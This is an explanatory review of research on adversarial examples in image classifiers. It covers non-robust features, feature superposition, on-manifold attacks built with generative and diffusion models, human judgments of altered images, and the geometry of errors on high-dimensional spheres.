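When the targets are random, the wrong labels largely cancel out. For a test image that is weakly correlated with all N training images, the mislabelling term shrinks like 1/N and the perturbation term only like 1/√N, so the perturbation term dominates when N is large enough.

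When every label is flipped, the contributions of the mislabelled images don't cancel. In the simplest case, the N training images are exactly perpendicular to each other, have length √d in d dimensions and receive equal weights. Let S be the sum of y·(x·z) over the training images x, where y is the correct label of x and z is the test image. The first network's answer is the sign of S. The new network's answer is the sign of −S/N + εS/√(Nd), where the first term comes from the mislabelled images and the second from the perturbations, which have length ε. The two networks agree only if ε is greater than √(d/N).

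But the theorem requires ε to be well below √(d/N), so in this case the new network misclassifies natural images, just as −x1 does. Kumano and colleagues extend the theory to flipped labels only by assuming that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features. The theory thus accounts for random targets much better than for fixed ones, which were the stronger test. It also doesn't apply directly to CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training images cannot all be nearly perpendicular in 3,072 dimensions.

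*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops the condition on the images by assuming a very wide network whose weights barely change during training. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of training images, plus a remainder. With the simplest loss function, the sum can grow with training time and the square root of the number of dimensions, while the remainder stays roughly the same size. The remainder presumably includes the effect of the random starting weights.

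These perturbations are weighted sums of training images, so they lie inside the subspace that contains the data, while the perturbations in Melamed's theorem are perpendicular to it. They may still lead off the curved manifold of natural images, because adding and subtracting thousands of photographs does not produce a natural image.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network and carry almost no usable information about the classes. To make a network classify a dog as a plane, the standard attack changes the picture to lower that network's loss for "plane". Nakkiran's attack also keeps the loss for "dog" low in ten other networks trained on the same images. It therefore avoids changes that would push the other networks toward classifying the picture as a plane.

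The attack succeeded against its target 98.6 per cent of the time under the usual limit of 8/255 per coordinate. Only 0.8 per cent of its examples transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1 per cent for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with each class moved to the next one in the list. The table gives the shares of test images for which the new network predicted the true class and the next class, which was the label on similar-looking training images. For comparison, the last column gives the share of true-class predictions expected if all predictions other than the next class were spread evenly over the remaining nine classes.

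| Attack | Size limit | True class | Next class | True class if the other answers were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 per coordinate | 23.7% | 40.4% | 6.6% |
| Nakkiran's | 8/255 per coordinate | 2.5% | 75.9% | 2.7% |
| PGD | Length of 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% | 8.1% |
| Nakkiran's | Length of 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% | 3.2% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's examples predicted the true class no more often than this benchmark, so they learned essentially nothing about it from the perturbations. They learned to associate the visible content of the images with the shifted labels, which is the equivalent of −x1.

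The PGD rows support Ilyas and colleagues, but less strongly than the original experiment does. Engstrom and colleagues say that their networks relied more on non-robust features than on visible ones when the two indicated different classes. In Nakkiran's replication, this was true when the perturbation's overall length was limited, but not when the change to each coordinate was limited. Which features a network relies on more seems to depend on the attack and the training.

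The result is hard to reconcile with the shifted-manifold explanation. Nakkiran's attack also moves images across the first network's boundary, so if the second network's boundary had stayed close to the moved images, it should have recovered the first boundary, but it did not. Shamir and colleagues could answer that these perturbations push images in many different directions, so the moved images do not form a single shifted manifold. The result is also a problem for any version of the distillation explanation that treats all of a network's errors as equally informative.

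Kumano's theory for wide networks suggests why the attack works. If a perturbation is a weighted sum of training images plus a remainder, networks trained on the same data should share the sum but not the part of the remainder that comes from their random starting weights. Opposing ten other networks would then cancel most of what they share with the target and leave what is specific to it.

Nakkiran describes the attack as an attempt to step only in off-manifold directions, assuming that the on-manifold part of the gradient contains features and the off-manifold part is random. The experiment doesn't establish this division, because the attack removes whatever other networks respond to, whether it lies on or off the manifold. The attack would also avoid a useful low-variance direction, such as x2 in the example with two normal distributions. So some perturbations are uninformative, but not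 necessarily the off-manifold ones.

Nakkiran also found that fragility can come from fitting the training labels too closely. The images were all black or all white, with slight noise in every pixel and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. The network was robust after one epoch, but by the end of training a change of 0.01 altered its answer for almost every test image. The noise makes the data vary in every pixel, so the fragility doesn't come from directions in which the data never varies.

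Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and they accept that Nakkiran's do not. Nakkiran's examples don't transfer to other models, and a classifier trained on them doesn't generalize to natural data. Ilyas and colleagues say this supports their link between transfer and usefulness for training. Nakkiran says that such examples are abundant, but ordinary PGD does not isolate them, and isolating them took a special search.

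### Interference between stored features

A more recent proposal is that the weakness comes from how a network stores features. A layer with n numbers can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than n features by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap does little harm if few features are active at once, as is usual with natural images, but an attacker can activate many at once.

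Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of the directions for 50 other features. Activating each of those features by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the network's reading for "cat", although each feature alone adds only 0.01.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In an image classifier, they had to estimate the stored features with another network. By that estimate, a PGD attack raised the average number of active features near the output from 126 to 351.

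Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling experiment by suggesting that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not run that experiment on their own networks. The rise in active features would also fit a perturbation full of ordinary non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis also acknowledge that they could not control superposition directly in the image classifier, so they cannot say how much of the classifier's fragility is due to superposition.

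*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial task in which the true class can be recomputed after an attack. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the class with the most evidence is correct. When the network had fewer dimensions than classes, PGD perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between the classes' representations, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When it had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that flipped the network's answer also changed the true class.

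Correlations between inputs may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on uncorrelated inputs arranged their features differently each time, and attacks transferred only 5 per cent of the time. Strong correlations made every network arrange its features in nearly the same way, and transfer rose to 98 per cent. Training on the same data can therefore give networks the same weaknesses, even when those weaknesses are not useful features.

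The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues measured how an attack shifted the scores of classes other than the original and the target, then compared those shifts with the ones the overlaps predict. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the network had to pass everything through two numbers, but only 0.16 when it could use ten. The two-number network was only 59 per cent accurate.

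Strong weight decay produced a similar effect without a built-in bottleneck, raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Regularisation may also squeeze features together, which complicates the idea that it makes networks more robust by shrinking leftover weights. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

They expect such perturbations to lie off the manifold in general, because natural images do not activate features in these combinations, though each feature may still be useful. In the artificial task, the attack usually increases some inputs that are real evidence for the target class, along with others that matter only because their directions overlap. A perturbation can therefore carry information about the classes and still work mainly through combinations of features that never occur in natural images.

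### What would each explanation imply about the learned concept?

If a perturbation reverses a non-robust feature, it reveals part of the rule that the classifier learned from natural images. That rule works well on natural images, and training on more of them would probably strengthen it. It is wrong by human standards, because people do not let a faint pattern outweigh the visible animal. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon because people decide which changes should not matter.

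If the shifted-manifold explanation is right, success in the relabelling experiment shows only that the second network copied the first one's boundary, not that the off-manifold direction predicts anything. The classifier's failure would then show how it extends its concept to regions the labels left open. The same would be true if leftover starting weights explained the failure, though they are less likely to explain errors that networks share.

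If a classifier represents features in superposition, it could learn suitable features for "cat" and still assign the label wrongly when many unrelated features are slightly active. The rule it uses to combine features would then not match the human concept.

A single off-manifold error is not enough to identify which of these causes produced it. Checking whether the perturbation transfers to an independently trained network gives some indication, since Nakkiran's uninformative perturbations hardly transferred, but it is not conclusive because networks can also share patterns of interference. Training a new network on relabelled examples is a more direct test of whether a set of perturbations carries class information, provided the targets are fixed and visible features point to the wrong class.

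## How are on-manifold adversarial examples found with generative models?

Stutz and colleagues look for images that fool a classifier without engineered noise. They change an image's latent code instead of its pixels, so the result stays on the generator's manifold. The method works as intended only if the generator's images are natural and the changed image still belongs to its original class. Both conditions are hard to meet for photographs.

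### Searching in latent space

The search starts from an image x with the correct label y and has four steps:

1. Encode the image to get its latent code z.
2. Look for a small change to the code, ζ, that makes the classifier's loss on the decoded image as large as possible.
3. Decode z + ζ to get the new image.
4. Make sure that the new image still belongs to class y.

The second step solves

max over ζ of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with every coordinate of ζ between −η and η,

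where dec is the decoder, f the classifier, L its loss and η the size limit. The ordinary attack has the same objective without the decoder. Stutz and colleagues solve both with repeated gradient steps, at most 40 from each of five random starting points, and stop when the label changes. They set the limit to 0.3 in both cases, but the two limits are not comparable, since one applies to latent coordinates and the other to pixel brightness.

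If the matrix J contains the rate at which each pixel of the generator's output changes with each latent coordinate, the gradient for the latent code is Jᵀ times the gradient for the pixels. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes the part of the pixel gradient that is perpendicular to the generator's manifold.

In the three-coordinate world, for example, a decoder could turn the code (z1, z2) into the image (z1, z2, 0.5). Starting from (0.4, 0.5, 0.5), a latent search has to raise z1 by a little over 0.1 to flip the label of either classifier A or classifier B. Because the decoder fixes the third coordinate at 0.5, the search cannot reveal that B also uses it.

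### Which class does the new image belong to?

Stutz defines an on-manifold adversarial example as a changed image x̃ for which the classifier's prediction f(x̃) is not y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′, where p(y | x̃) is the true probability that x̃ belongs to class y. If 70 per cent of the images that look exactly like x̃ are 5s and 30 per cent are 6s, the correct class is 5.

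These probabilities exist only for images that can occur, so Stutz and colleagues apply the definition only where x̃ has a probability above zero. If an ordinary adversarial example lies outside the support of the data, the definition gives it no correct class, much as the no-label version of the argument would. This is a limit of the definition, and a person could still label the image.

Stutz's definition also implies that a classifier that always returns the most probable class cannot have on-manifold adversarial examples, whatever features it uses. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, a small drop in x2 flipped the best classifier's answer at the average positive point. This is not an error under the definition, because the changed point is more likely to come from the negative class. But if x2 were a faint texture in a photograph of a dog, people would still see a dog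 and call the new answer wrong.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgment as the standard instead. Its definition of "unrestricted" adversarial examples, which have no limit on how much the pixels change, requires that people's most common label for the altered image match their most common label for the original. People must also rate altered images as about as real as unaltered ones. Researchers can test both conditions on photographs, for which they cannot compute p(y | x̃).

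### One generator per class

Stutz and colleagues handle the fourth step by training a separate generator for each class and searching only the latent space of the one that matches the image's correct label. A generator trained only on 5s should produce only 5s, whatever latent code it is given, so they don't estimate p(y | x̃) for each new image either.

Their generators are VAE-GANs, which combine a variational autoencoder (VAE) with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A VAE is an autoencoder whose training keeps the latent codes close to a simple distribution, here a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. A GAN trains a generator alongside a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. In a VAE-GAN, the decoder learns both to rebuild its training images and to produce images that the discriminator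 classifies as real.

Using one generator per class assumes that each generator produces only images of its class and that the classes don't overlap much. Suppose that 5s and 6s are equally common, and that 2 in every thousand 5s and 3 in every thousand 6s look like a particular scrawl. A good generator of 5s can produce the scrawl, but 60 per cent of such scrawls are 6s. The search would therefore count "6" as an error, even though it is the correct answer by the definition.

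Stutz and colleagues also tried a single generator for all classes, which lets the search cross from one class into another. They reduced the limit on each latent coordinate from 0.3 to 0.1 to prevent this, but some of the resulting characters still belonged to a different class from the originals. Classifiers trained on these examples were slightly less accurate on test images than classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

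### Letters, clothes and faces

The experiments use four image datasets. In the first, FONTS, a program draws the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, then randomly shifts, shears, scales and rotates them, with six numbers describing these changes. The program serves as the decoder, so the manifold is known exactly. The other datasets are EMNIST's handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST's small greyscale pictures of clothing, and CelebA's photographs of celebrities, which the classifier sorts into male and female. The researchers had to train generators for these three.

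The true class can be in doubt even when the manifold is known. The program rotates letters by up to 90 degrees, and an H on its side can look a lot like an I with serifs, but the program would still label it H.

Stutz and colleagues measured how far an ordinary adversarial example had moved from the FONTS manifold by searching for the closest image that the program could draw with the same letter and typeface. This was almost always the original test image, so the perturbation pointed almost entirely away from the manifold. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold by the flat space through the test image and 50 similar images, and got much the same result.

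Random noise would do much the same, so the more informative result on EMNIST is that the on-manifold examples lay closer to the space of similar images than ordinary adversarial examples did. That space was built without the generators, so this is partly independent evidence that the latent search stays near real digits.

Stutz and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why ordinary attacks leave the manifold. A well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero at every natural image near x. If the loss is constant along the manifold, its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the manifold. This can only be approximately true of real classifiers, because the loss must rise somewhere along the manifold between x and any on-manifold adversarial example.

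Ordinary perturbations resembled random noise, while the on-manifold changes affected recognisable parts of the image. On FONTS, they moved or turned the whole letter. On EMNIST, they made strokes bolder or thinner and removed the tail of an 8, and on Fashion-MNIST they removed the collar of a pullover. The CelebA results were mostly unrealistic because the generators could not reproduce faces well.

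On-manifold examples were also considerably harder to find, and they usually changed the pixels more. Shamir and colleagues found something similar in their autoencoder experiments, where attacks confined to the manifold needed perturbations several times as large as unrestricted attacks did. Both kinds of example transferred poorly between networks, so an error can lie on the manifold and still be specific to one network. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, success rates of 80 per cent or more could fall to 10 per cent or less when the attacker had to create the examples using a different network.

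Stutz and colleagues found that on-manifold errors were closely linked to ordinary test errors. They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, the classifiers made fewer test errors and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. The researchers conclude that resisting on-manifold attacks is essentially generalisation, because an on-manifold adversarial example is a natural image that the classifier gets wrong. The link was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, they think because the generated images were not close enough to real ones.

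### Other ways to search

Some methods replace the gradient search with random sampling near the original code. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) start with 25 randomly changed copies of a code. They keep the ten whose images bring the classifier closest to an error, mix and change them to make new codes, and repeat until one image fools the classifier. This method needs only the classifier's output probabilities.

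Other methods compute an ordinary attack on the pixels and then project the result back onto the manifold. Doing this only once may achieve little. On FONTS, the closest point on the manifold to an ordinary adversarial example was nearly always the original image, which suggests that projection would usually undo the attack. One of the two approaches in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* avoids this by restricting the pixel perturbation from the start to a flat space estimated from the data. The other searches through GANs and VAEs that receive the class label as an extra input.

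Most recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To generate an image, a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, often following a text prompt. Many of these models work on a compressed latent version of the image and decode it at the end.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, turn a photograph into a partly noisy latent code by running the last five of a diffusion model's 20 denoising steps backwards. They then run those steps forwards, shifting the code slightly after each one to make the classifier less sure of the right class. The remaining steps tend to smooth the shift into natural-looking content. With at most 720 queries per image, their best version without extra guidance cut the average accuracy of eleven classifiers from 89.4 to 12.1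 per cent.

*NatADiff* (2025) starts from pure noise and steers the picture towards the boundary between its intended class and another. For example, it might aim for a burger that the classifier mistakes for a banana. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) directly changes an image's latent code in a diffusion model's autoencoder and skips the denoising steps, so only the decoder keeps the picture natural.

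Diffusion models produce much better photographs than Stutz's generators did, but their latent spaces are far larger. The diffusion model that Maryam and colleagues used has 16,384 latent coordinates, while Stutz's learned generators had ten per class. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values, so a latent space of this size does not by itself confine the search to a lower-dimensional part of input space. Only the model's training makes unnatural images less likely.

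### What the generator leaves out

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes a generator's manifold as only "hopefully similar" to the data manifold. For example, the generator may be unable to produce some natural images. A latent search cannot find a classifier's errors on those images, so a failed search is weak evidence that the classifier makes no errors on the data manifold.

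The search may also skip images that the generator can produce. When they used learned generators, Stutz and colleagues kept each of the ten latent coordinates between −2 and 2. If the latent codes follow the intended normal distribution, about 37 per cent of them have at least one coordinate outside that range.

Such limits exist because unusual codes tend to give bad pictures. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) studies this trade-off in StyleGAN, a widely used image generator, by pulling the codes towards their average. According to the paper, pulling too hard can make the generated images less diverse and artificially inflate the share that count as valid. The lost images may include the unusual natural ones on which a classifier seems most likely to fail.

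Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on on-manifold examples with their correct labels. With the exact FONTS decoder, this clearly improved accuracy on test images, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. Imperfect generators were probably the reason, since the benefit returned when the researchers trained on images shifted, sheared or rotated to fool the classifier, which requires no generator.

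### When the class changes

Maryam and colleagues asked 364 people to judge the images that their searches produced. Two people looked at each image and either chose a class or said that it didn't belong to the domain, for instance because it wasn't a handwritten digit. For the larger of the two initial step sizes, the table shows how many of the images that fooled the classifier were valid and still in their original class.

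| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 36 of 99 (36%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 (12%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 (10%) | 5 of 69 (7%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 9 of 14 (64%) | 23 of 85 (27%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| ImageNet pizzas | 15 of 25 (60%) | 44 of 99 (44%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

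In most rows, more than half of the apparent errors do not count as on-manifold adversarial examples. The percentages are slightly pessimistic, because the researchers counted an image as valid only if both people judged it valid. People accepted 73 of the 99 MNIST images from the VAE as digits, but 37 of those 73 had changed class, so the classifier's new answer may have been correct for some of them.

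The GANs were given the class label as an input and the diffusion models were given a prompt naming the class, yet both often produced something else after the search had changed their latent codes. This casts some doubt on Stutz's assumption that a generator built for one class stays within it. Stutz's searches were less prone to this problem because they limited the change to each latent coordinate, whereas Maryam's search had no such limit and doubled its step whenever it stopped making progress.

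*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) reports that, in an earlier study with human judges, images that fooled a high-quality classifier were more likely to be invalid than images that fooled a poor one. Presumably the search has to move further from ordinary images to change a good classifier's answer. Synthetic tasks avoid the uncertainty about whether an image is valid when a program can compute its true class, which isn't possible for photographs.

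Some methods steer the image towards another class. In one version of their attack, Chen and colleagues push the diffusion model towards the wrong class to which the classifier currently assigns the highest probability. At its strongest, this lowered average accuracy from 12.1 to 6.1 per cent, but the researchers acknowledge that it can add features of the other class to the picture, so a classifier that responds to those features may be partly right.

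Realism scores do not reliably reveal such changes. Chen and colleagues measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more similar. The strong steering raised the FID from 59.6 to 67.4, while unaltered photographs scored 57.8. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for laser-scanner images, where stronger steering moved the results away from real data. But the FID would hardly change if a search turned half the cats in a collection into convincing dogs and as many dogs into convincing cats, even though every converted picture would have the wrong label.

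*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) moves an image's latent code towards an example from another class and uses representation-based measures to check that the result stays close in meaning to the original. This check is more relevant than FID, but it doesn't include human judgments of what the images show.

### Can people spot the alterations?

Fazlija and colleagues tested whether altered photographs look real to people. They ran six attacks on 2,966 ImageNet photographs, targeting a network with adversarial training. Three of the attacks use diffusion models, and three only change colours. A separate group of people judged each attack, with 346 participants in all. After passing tests of colour vision and comprehension, each person rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

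| Attack | Type | Success against the network | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

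The researchers had decided to count a gap of up to 0.2 as practical equivalence, but every attack's gap was much larger. AdvPP had the smallest gap, but it rarely fooled the network and also made people less sure about the real photographs.

DiffAttack's images often had unnaturally smooth textures or garbled writing, while AdvPP's had sharpened edges and deformed backgrounds. ACA produced essentially new pictures, with the main object drawn abstractly. If the images from these attacks lie on a manifold at all, it is the generator's manifold, not that of ImageNet photographs.

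The conditions made the alterations easier to notice than they might be elsewhere, because participants had just practised telling altered pictures from real ones and the researchers had removed real photographs with obvious edits. Attacks on an adversarially trained network may also need to make larger changes. More importantly for the question of learned concepts, participants rated only whether a picture looked altered, and a picture of a lizard can look badly smoothed and still show a lizard.

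Automated rankings differed sharply from the participants' judgments. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight common measures of image quality, Natural Color Fool scored best, although people found it easiest to spot. AdvPP and ACA ranked last. This weakens claims of realism that rest on such measures alone. In Chen's comparison, for example, DiffAttack and ACA have FID values of 65.4 and 64.8, not far above the 57.8 for unaltered photographs, although Fazlija's participants recognised both as altered. Chen's own attack, at 59.6, may well look better, but human ratings would be needed to establish that.

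*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a method that trains an additional network for each picture and leaves the latent code unchanged. The network adjusts the diffusion model until the classifier makes the chosen error. People judged whether each picture had kept its class and how realistic it was, and could say that they were unsure. They rated HyNeA's pictures as up to 90 per cent more realistic than those of earlier methods. This figure compares HyNeA with other generators, so it doesn't show how close the pictures come to real photographs.

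Even if people rated HyNeA's pictures as highly realistic, that would not prove the pictures are on the manifold. HyNeA's training rewards pictures that change the classifier's answer while staying close to the starting picture pixel by pixel, which is also the goal of an ordinary attack. A sufficiently flexible generator could do both by adding a faint pattern of noise that people can't see, so they would still rate the result as realistic.

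## What do on-manifold errors show about a learned concept?

When a classifier makes an error on the data manifold, the rule it has learned is wrong at that point. The error may be a small inaccuracy at the edge of a good concept, or it may come from relying on the wrong feature. Two studies with different results used tasks with exactly known manifolds, so the images could not contain hidden noise from a generator. In one, a classifier that made no mistakes on millions of random points had errors close to nearly all of them. In the other, a very accurate classifier made few errors on the manifold, mostly on hard cases.

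### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in a 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. The correct rule uses only a point's distance from the centre. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new random points.

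The researchers then searched for errors with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after every step. This keeps the point on the same sphere, so its true class cannot change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from those points. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the researchers let the search continue, they also found flat slices through the centre in which the network misclassified the whole outer circle.

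The average distance to an error was about 0.7 with 100 dimensions. The search found no errors with fewer than 100 dimensions, though some may still have existed.

### How wrong can an accurate rule be?

It is hard to read off what rule such a network has learned, so Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler one, the quadratic network. After a suitable rotation of the axes, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

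and answers "outer" if the sum is above 1. The squares z₁² to z₅₀₀² add up to 1 on the inner sphere and to 1.69 on the outer one. The rule is therefore right everywhere if, and only if, every coefficient α lies between 1/1.69, which is about 0.59, and 1.

Suppose the first coefficient is 1.2 and the other 499 are 0.8. A random point on the inner sphere has about 1/500 of its squared length along any one axis, so its sum is about 0.8008 and the network correctly classifies it as inner. But where z₁ is 1 and every other coordinate is 0, the sum is 1.2 and the network is wrong. Errors begin where the first axis accounts for half of the squared length, which almost never happens at random. The nearest errors are about 0.77 away from a typical point.

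Errors are closer to typical points when more coefficients are outside the allowed range. Suppose half the coefficients are 1.2 and half are 0.4, so none is in the range. A random inner point divides its squared length almost equally between the two halves, and its sum is again about 0.8. The network misclassifies the point only if more than three-quarters of its squared length is in the half with coefficient 1.2, which happens to fewer than one random point in a trillion. But a typical point has to move only about 0.26 to reach an error.

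Real training can produce something similar. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the quadratic network learned coefficients that were all in the allowed range. With a fixed set of a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper's text reports 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, while the caption to its histogram gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. The two may describe different training runs. Both error rates are rough because they come from a normal approximation that is inaccurate for such rare events. In the half-and-half example, that approximation gives about 8 × 10⁻¹³, but the true figure is about 10⁻¹⁷.

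So this network learned an unevenly weighted substitute for distance from the centre. The substitute gives the same answer as the true distance for practically every random point, because the coefficients that are too high and those that are too low average out. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that, in 2,000 dimensions, a rule could ignore 62 per cent of the coordinates and still have an estimated error rate of only 10⁻¹⁴.

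Further training does not necessarily correct such a rule. When the researchers started the quadratic network with all its coefficients in the allowed range, training lowered its average loss but raised its worst-case loss, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. Training minimizes the average loss, and the points that the wrong rule misclassifies are too rare to affect that average.

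### Why the errors are so close

Gilmer and colleagues also prove that errors on the sphere have to be close to most points. For any classifier that gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 per cent gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. To push the limit out to 0.5, the error rate would have to fall below about one in 10²⁸.

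The reason is that almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. The errors are farthest from a typical point if they form a single cap around one pole, but even a cap covering 1 per cent of the surface reaches nearly to the equator.

The networks' errors were about as far from typical points as their error rates allowed, so the distance of 0.18 is not a sign of an especially bad concept. The quadratic network's coefficients are better evidence of a wrong concept, because they show that the network treats directions differently when it should treat them all alike.

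The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors on the sphere. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe Gilmer's result as covering even an optimal classifier, but a classifier with no errors on the sphere has no on-manifold adversarial examples there.

The same geometry also seems unlikely to explain errors on real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1 per cent of the data and was an average of 6.59 away from the images. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors only 1.3 away on average, much closer than the geometry required. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured photographs at several resolutions and found that the region occupied by each class shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows. Most theorems that explain errors by geometry assume that classes are spread out much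 more evenly.

### Errors on drawings of curves

In the curves task of Kindermans and Staats, people can look at an error and judge whether it is excusable, which they can't do with the spheres because those are not pictures. The network decides whether a drawn curve crosses itself. It was usually wrong after faint changes to the pixels but still 94.8 per cent accurate after the most effective change to the underlying latent numbers.

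They measured how hard each drawing was by searching for the smallest change to its latent numbers that altered the true answer. They guided the search with a different network, trained on curves from another formula, so that the tested network's mistakes wouldn't affect the measure. The smallest distance they tried was enough to change the true answer for about 6 per cent of ordinary drawings, compared with 53 per cent of the drawings that the network got wrong without any attack. In many of the drawings it got wrong, the crossing is hard for people to spot too.

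The on-manifold adversarial errors were also closer to the true boundary than ordinary drawings were, though not as close as the unprovoked errors. The errors from pixel attacks were no closer than ordinary drawings, and many were curves with large, obvious loops.

On this evidence, the network's concept of a crossing is nearly right, and its on-manifold errors are mostly inaccuracies at the edge of that concept. The network also scored 98.72 per cent on curves from the other formula, almost the same as on its own test drawings. It would probably have done worse if it had only learned a quirk of its training drawings.

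However, the figure of 94.8 per cent may be too favourable. The latent search is designed to change the network's answer, and an easy way to do that is to make a curve really cross itself. The network's new answer is then correct, so the attempt ends without finding an error. The rescaling step prevents this on the spheres. A search that kept the true answer fixed might have found more errors on the curves.

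### Where is the true boundary?

The drawing program calculates 100 points along each curve from the latent numbers, joins them with straight lines, and checks whether any of the lines cross. Every list of latent numbers therefore has a true answer, and the true boundary in latent space is where a curve just touches itself.

The program also draws the picture from these points, setting each pixel's brightness by its distance to the nearest point. Hardly any 60 by 60 arrays of pixels could have been drawn from 100 points like this. If an attack brightens a few pixels in an empty corner, no list of points could have produced the result, so the program has nothing to check. The true boundary therefore doesn't extend to the rest of pixel space.

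Kindermans and Staats measured accuracy against different standards for latent attacks and pixel attacks. After a latent attack, they recalculated the true answer for the new drawing. They could not do this after a pixel attack, so they kept the original drawing's answer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat these as separate definitions of an adversarial example, one comparing the classifier's answer with the true class of the changed input and the other with the class of the original.

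The pixel failures are still errors by human judgement. We could also extend the rule into pixel space, for example by giving every image the answer of the nearest drawing. Nearly all the attacked images would then keep their original answers.

But calling these errors conceptual suggests that the network has confused crossing with something else, and its performance on real drawings counts against that. It has learned to separate curves that cross from curves that don't, but not to ignore faint marks away from the curve, which none of its training drawings contained.

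Kindermans and Staats then added random noise to the training drawings, with a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel, so that the network could learn this. The noise had a typical length of 4.8, compared with 0.15 for the attack. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86 to 92.84 per cent, and the remaining errors were mostly close to the true boundary, like the network's errors on unaltered drawings.

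This is good evidence for the undetermined-label version of the argument about off-manifold tests. The noise added correct answers for noisy pictures but no information about crossings, and it removed about 92 per cent of the successful attacks. However, the attack still did much more damage than random noise of the same length, and most of its effect still came from the off-manifold part of the perturbation.

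### Why do the two studies disagree?

One difference between the spheres and the curves is the dimension of the manifold. The surface of a sphere in 500-dimensional space has 499 dimensions. The curves have 1,200 latent numbers, but a drawing depends only on its 100 points, which have 200 coordinates. Because the program centres and rescales every curve, the manifold of drawings has at most 197 dimensions, and probably far fewer in practice, since neighbouring points on a smooth curve nearly determine each other. On the spheres, the search found no errors below 100 dimensions.

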